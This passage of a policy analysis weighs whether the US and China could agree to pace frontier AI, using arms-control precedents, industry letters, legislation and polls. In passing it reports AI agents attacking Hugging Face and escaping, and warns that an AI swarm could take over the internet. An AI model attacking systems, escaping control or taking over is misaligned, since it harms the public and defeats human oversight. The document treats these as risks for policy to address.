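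Inspectors' speed can also be measured. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and tests in which experts try to defeat the checks. For example, a team could hide a mock training run in a cooperating data centre and record how long inspectors took to find it and how much the search cost. Repeated trials would give a measured value for M, though only for the tricks the team had thought of. Drills could measure how long a paused laboratory takes to restart.

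The access that each government offers during a pilot would give some evidence of how much it would sacrifice to avoid a disaster or to come first, though no pilot can measure this. A government that would not let foreign inspectors count chips at one commercial data centre would be very unlikely to accept the inspections that a five-year pause requires.

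## When rivals have agreed before, and whether those conditions hold now

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now, yet they agreed to set up a hotline, follow rules for their navies and destroy a whole class of missiles. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin explained why such agreements are possible. Enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting the damage if one starts, and spending less on preparing for it. Schelling and Halperin counted any cooperation towards these aims as arms control, including informal understandings.

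Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane's *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) examines three factors that affect whether shared interests lead to cooperation: how far the players' interests overlap, how many players there are, and how much the future affects today's choices (the "shadow of the future"). Suppose two countries repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma every year, scoring 57 each if both are cautious, 80 for a country that races alone, and 42 each if both race. If either country races, the other races in every later year. Let w be the chance that there is a next year to play. The expected total is then 57/(1 − w) for caution and 80 + 42w/(1 − w) for cheating, so caution is better once w is above about 61 per cent.

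Two navies expect to meet again next year, so the threat of later retaliation can restrain them. That threat will do little to restrain a government that expects the race to superintelligence to produce one permanent winner, because it sees little chance of another round.

### Warnings and rules of the road

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev offering a settlement. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for written messages, which opened in August 1963. Neither side gave up any weapon or plan to get it. In the Six-Day War of 1967, Washington and Moscow used the line to explain what their fleets in the Mediterranean were doing.

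In the same period the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, which stop anyone from using them without authorisation. American officials described the general idea openly, partly so that Soviet planners would hear of it, but kept the designs secret. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though it is unclear how much the American hints helped. Each government wanted control of its own weapons anyway, and each was safer if the other's officers could not start a war by themselves.

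Rules for ships took longer to agree. In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Washington proposed talks that year, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. It required ships to stay clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

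American and Chinese officers have held similar talks since 1998, with less success. The talks did not prevent the collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001, and Beijing suspended them in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024. If Beijing treats the AI dialogue the same way, a dispute over Taiwan could interrupt it just when misreading an accident would be most dangerous.

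### Limits on missiles and chemicals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Soviet missiles of this kind threatened Western Europe, and from 1983 new American ones in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Inspectors saw the missiles destroyed, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country.

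The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty expired in 2001. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Moscow denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Washington also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. Inspections had worked well while they lasted, but the treaty had no good way to settle a later accusation or to deal with a third power.

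The Montreal Protocol dealt with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In May 1985 British scientists reported severe thinning of the ozone over Antarctica, and governments adopted the protocol in September 1987. By then DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes. Members agreed to cut production and to restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members. Poorer countries got more time and, from 1990, money from a joint fund. China joined in 1991. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals.

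Scientists also detected a violation of the protocol in China without on-site inspections. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising, and researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Stations abroad could detect the hidden production because CFC-11 drifts across borders, but a hidden AI training run leaves no comparable trace.

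### The accord on commercial cyber theft

The closest precedent for a US–China AI agreement is less encouraging. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, the Obama administration threatened to punish Chinese companies that profited from stolen American trade secrets. Obama and Xi then agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The deal did not cover ordinary spying. The two leaders also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline.

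In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline had begun before the accord, after the United States indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, and Xi was also reorganising his armed forces. The figures would have looked the same if the hackers had learned to hide better. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the accord, which Beijing denied, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

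### Five conditions and their exceptions

These cases suggest five conditions that make agreement between rivals more likely:

1. Both see the same danger, and recent events have made it vivid.
2. Few players have to agree.
3. Each can find out whether the other is keeping to the terms.
4. Both can see what they gain.
5. The leaders can commit their countries, which means making their own companies and armed forces comply and giving their successors a reason to continue.

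No single case fully met all five conditions. Coded locks required no agreement or checks, so a safety idea can spread if it also serves whoever adopts it. The hotline needed few checks because a government gained little by leaving it unused. The 2015 accord did not start from a shared danger and owed much to American threats. The Montreal Protocol is consistent with the second condition, even though nearly every country has joined it, because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs. The INF Treaty collapsed despite having the strictest checks.

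The list is also biased, because most of the cases are successes. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Hiroshima had made the danger vivid and only two powers mattered, but the talks failed. Washington wanted to keep its bombs until the controls worked, while Moscow wanted them destroyed first and was building its own. The first two conditions are not enough when one side leads and the other expects to catch up, which is close to the position of the United States and China in AI.

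### Developers who ask to be slowed down

DuPont's support helped the Montreal Protocol, and some American AI developers now want limits too. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Their reason, quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, is that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

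The letter's signatories ask for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they call for neither a stop nor a pause. Fortune (2026) describes the letter's language as careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the politics in Washington. Signing it therefore required little of the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more direct after his company's agents attacked Hugging Face. He says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself.

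Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable swarm with the faults of OpenAI's agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits with their governments' help, and those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman promised OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators.

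Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous, without giving up the American lead. A delay that long would erase a six-month lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too, so it probably requires his third step, coordination with China.

Amodei's terms make that step difficult. He wants to keep restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking machines, and to stop Chinese developers from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

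Some critics doubt the industry's motives, while others think it asks for too little. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) opposes letting AI companies regulate themselves, and notes that Anthropic is ahead and preparing to sell shares. A common speed limit on AI development could protect the leader's position. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". Alexandr Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, once urged Trump to win the AI war. VOA quotes a November essay in which he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are.

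Embedded evaluators are the best evidence that the companies mean what they say, because outsiders with that much access could embarrass them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Beijing would not trust an American evaluator's account of what happens at Anthropic, but inspectors could learn from the practice how to work inside a laboratory without exposing its secrets.

### What Washington could promise

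The US government has shown it can hold back American developers. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of the Anthropic models. These interventions followed few published rules, so a foreign government could not have predicted or relied on them.

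Trump is reluctant to use this power for a general slowdown. He told Fox News after the Shenzhen summit that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. The accord he signed with six AI companies in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The day after the signing, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for a new command for autonomous warfare. The plan does not break Trump's later understanding with Xi about human involvement, but it gives the Pentagon another reason to resist a strict written version.

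A president can agree to a hotline without Congress, but a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate. The INF Treaty passed by 93 votes to 5 and the Montreal Protocol by 83 to 0. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but a treaty would still need many Republican votes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports no clear consensus on what an AI law should contain.

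The FRONTIER Act would help most with an agreement. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The US government would be more likely to know about an escaped agent and would have clear legal power to stop it. The bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. A rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed.

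Congress agrees more easily on denying chips to China. In January 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip exports (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Members of both parties now want to put chip restrictions into the annual defence bill. Spying allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Chinese national have strengthened their case. If these restrictions become law, a president could no longer easily offer looser controls in return for Chinese limits.

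American voters want both caution and a lead. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the results of an AP-NORC survey:

| Opinion | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Its pace is about right | 27% |
| It is developing too slowly | 8% |
| Keeping AI under human control is extremely or very important | About 80% |
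| Competing with China on AI is extremely or very important | Slightly under half |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that most people wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it. Most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. An agreement that slowed both countries would satisfy these respondents better than an American slowdown alone.

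Public worry has not been enough to produce a law. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 per cent of American voters preferred to slow AI down in July 2023, against 8 per cent who wanted to speed it up. The issue has since become more important in elections. In one exit poll from the 2026 midterms, cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That question combines fear of AI with local anger about data centres, which an agreement with China would do little to calm.

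### What Beijing could promise

Xi faces fewer formal obstacles. He leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, has no term limit and needs no opposition votes. His government can also impose heavy losses on companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public days before what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. If Xi decided to limit AI training, Chinese developers could not openly campaign against him the way American companies can against Trump.

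China's control over its companies does not make its promises believable to other governments. It has no opposition party, free press or independent court that would expose a secret breach by the government. Companies do not always obey central orders either, as the illegal CFC producers showed. A foreign government would therefore have to rely more on its own checks in China than in the United States, where a congressional committee or a whistleblower might reveal cheating.

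The larger obstacle is Beijing's suspicion of American motives for proposing limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees of the 2024 Geneva talks, who said that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model helped revive the talks in 2026, so a vivid danger can partly overcome this suspicion.

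The suspicion is still strong. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Party newspaper, as calling Amodei's September proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. The charge is unfair to Amodei's safety concerns, but it is partly accurate because he wants China to coordinate while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips. Xi has endorsed the general aim. He said at Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but that account does not mention military decisions.

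Chinese companies would gain from an agreement that brought them more chips, but strict controls on publishing models would take away one of their main ways of winning users abroad. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance.

The Chinese public seems to put little pressure on the government to slow down. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited by Stanford University's AI Index, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population as a whole. An older study by the consultancy KPMG, which Axios reported in 2023, found that 86 per cent of people in China were confident their government could regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent in the United States. Some Chinese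 respondents may have avoided criticising their government. Even so, Xi would probably meet little public resistance if he accepted limits.

### What games and past timetables suggest

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. In this wargame, players act as governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty keeping them. Races made the game world less stable, company and national interests clashed, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of development. The games show plausible ways for an agreement to form or fail, but they cannot establish its probability, because the designers chose the rules, the players risked nothing, and the paper relies on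 facilitators' judgement rather than a controlled comparison.

Past cases give a rough idea of how long negotiations might take. The hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban crisis, and the Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the report on Antarctic ozone. The Incidents at Sea agreement took four years from the first American proposal, and the INF Treaty took six years from the start of formal talks. The two governments agreed on the AI incident channel about five months after Mythos first alarmed them, which fits this pattern.

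Limits on AI would have to keep up with a much faster-changing technology. If the length of hacking task that a model can manage keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the AI Security Institute's figure, it would grow about sixtyfold in the 28 months that the ozone agreement took. The trend may not last that long, but the models negotiators discuss at the first meeting will probably be obsolete by the last. An agreement that lets technical staff revise its limits would stay useful for longer. The Montreal Protocol allowed this, and its members tightened the original cuts within three years.

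### The conditions in December 2026

| Condition | State in December 2026 | Outcome it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A shared and vivid danger | Mythos and the escaped agents alarmed officials, but no agent from one country is known to have seriously harmed the other | Warnings and narrow safeguards |
| Few players | Two governments and a small number of developers lead, but open-weight models spread abilities and other countries control key parts of the chip supply | Early limits by the two powers, which would weaken unless others joined |
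| Checkable terms | Inspectors could count chips at declared sites, but could not easily check military software, agents or hidden data centres | Limits on very large training runs, if both sides allow access; elsewhere, promises without proof |
| Gains that both can see | Both gain from warnings, but a common ceiling would cost Washington its lead and a freeze would keep Beijing behind | Narrow safeguards alongside a continuing race |
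| Leaders able to commit | Trump and Xi can both restrain companies, but Trump opposes broad limits, Congress is divided and outsiders could not easily see whether Xi kept his word | Executive agreements that cost little and that a successor could drop |
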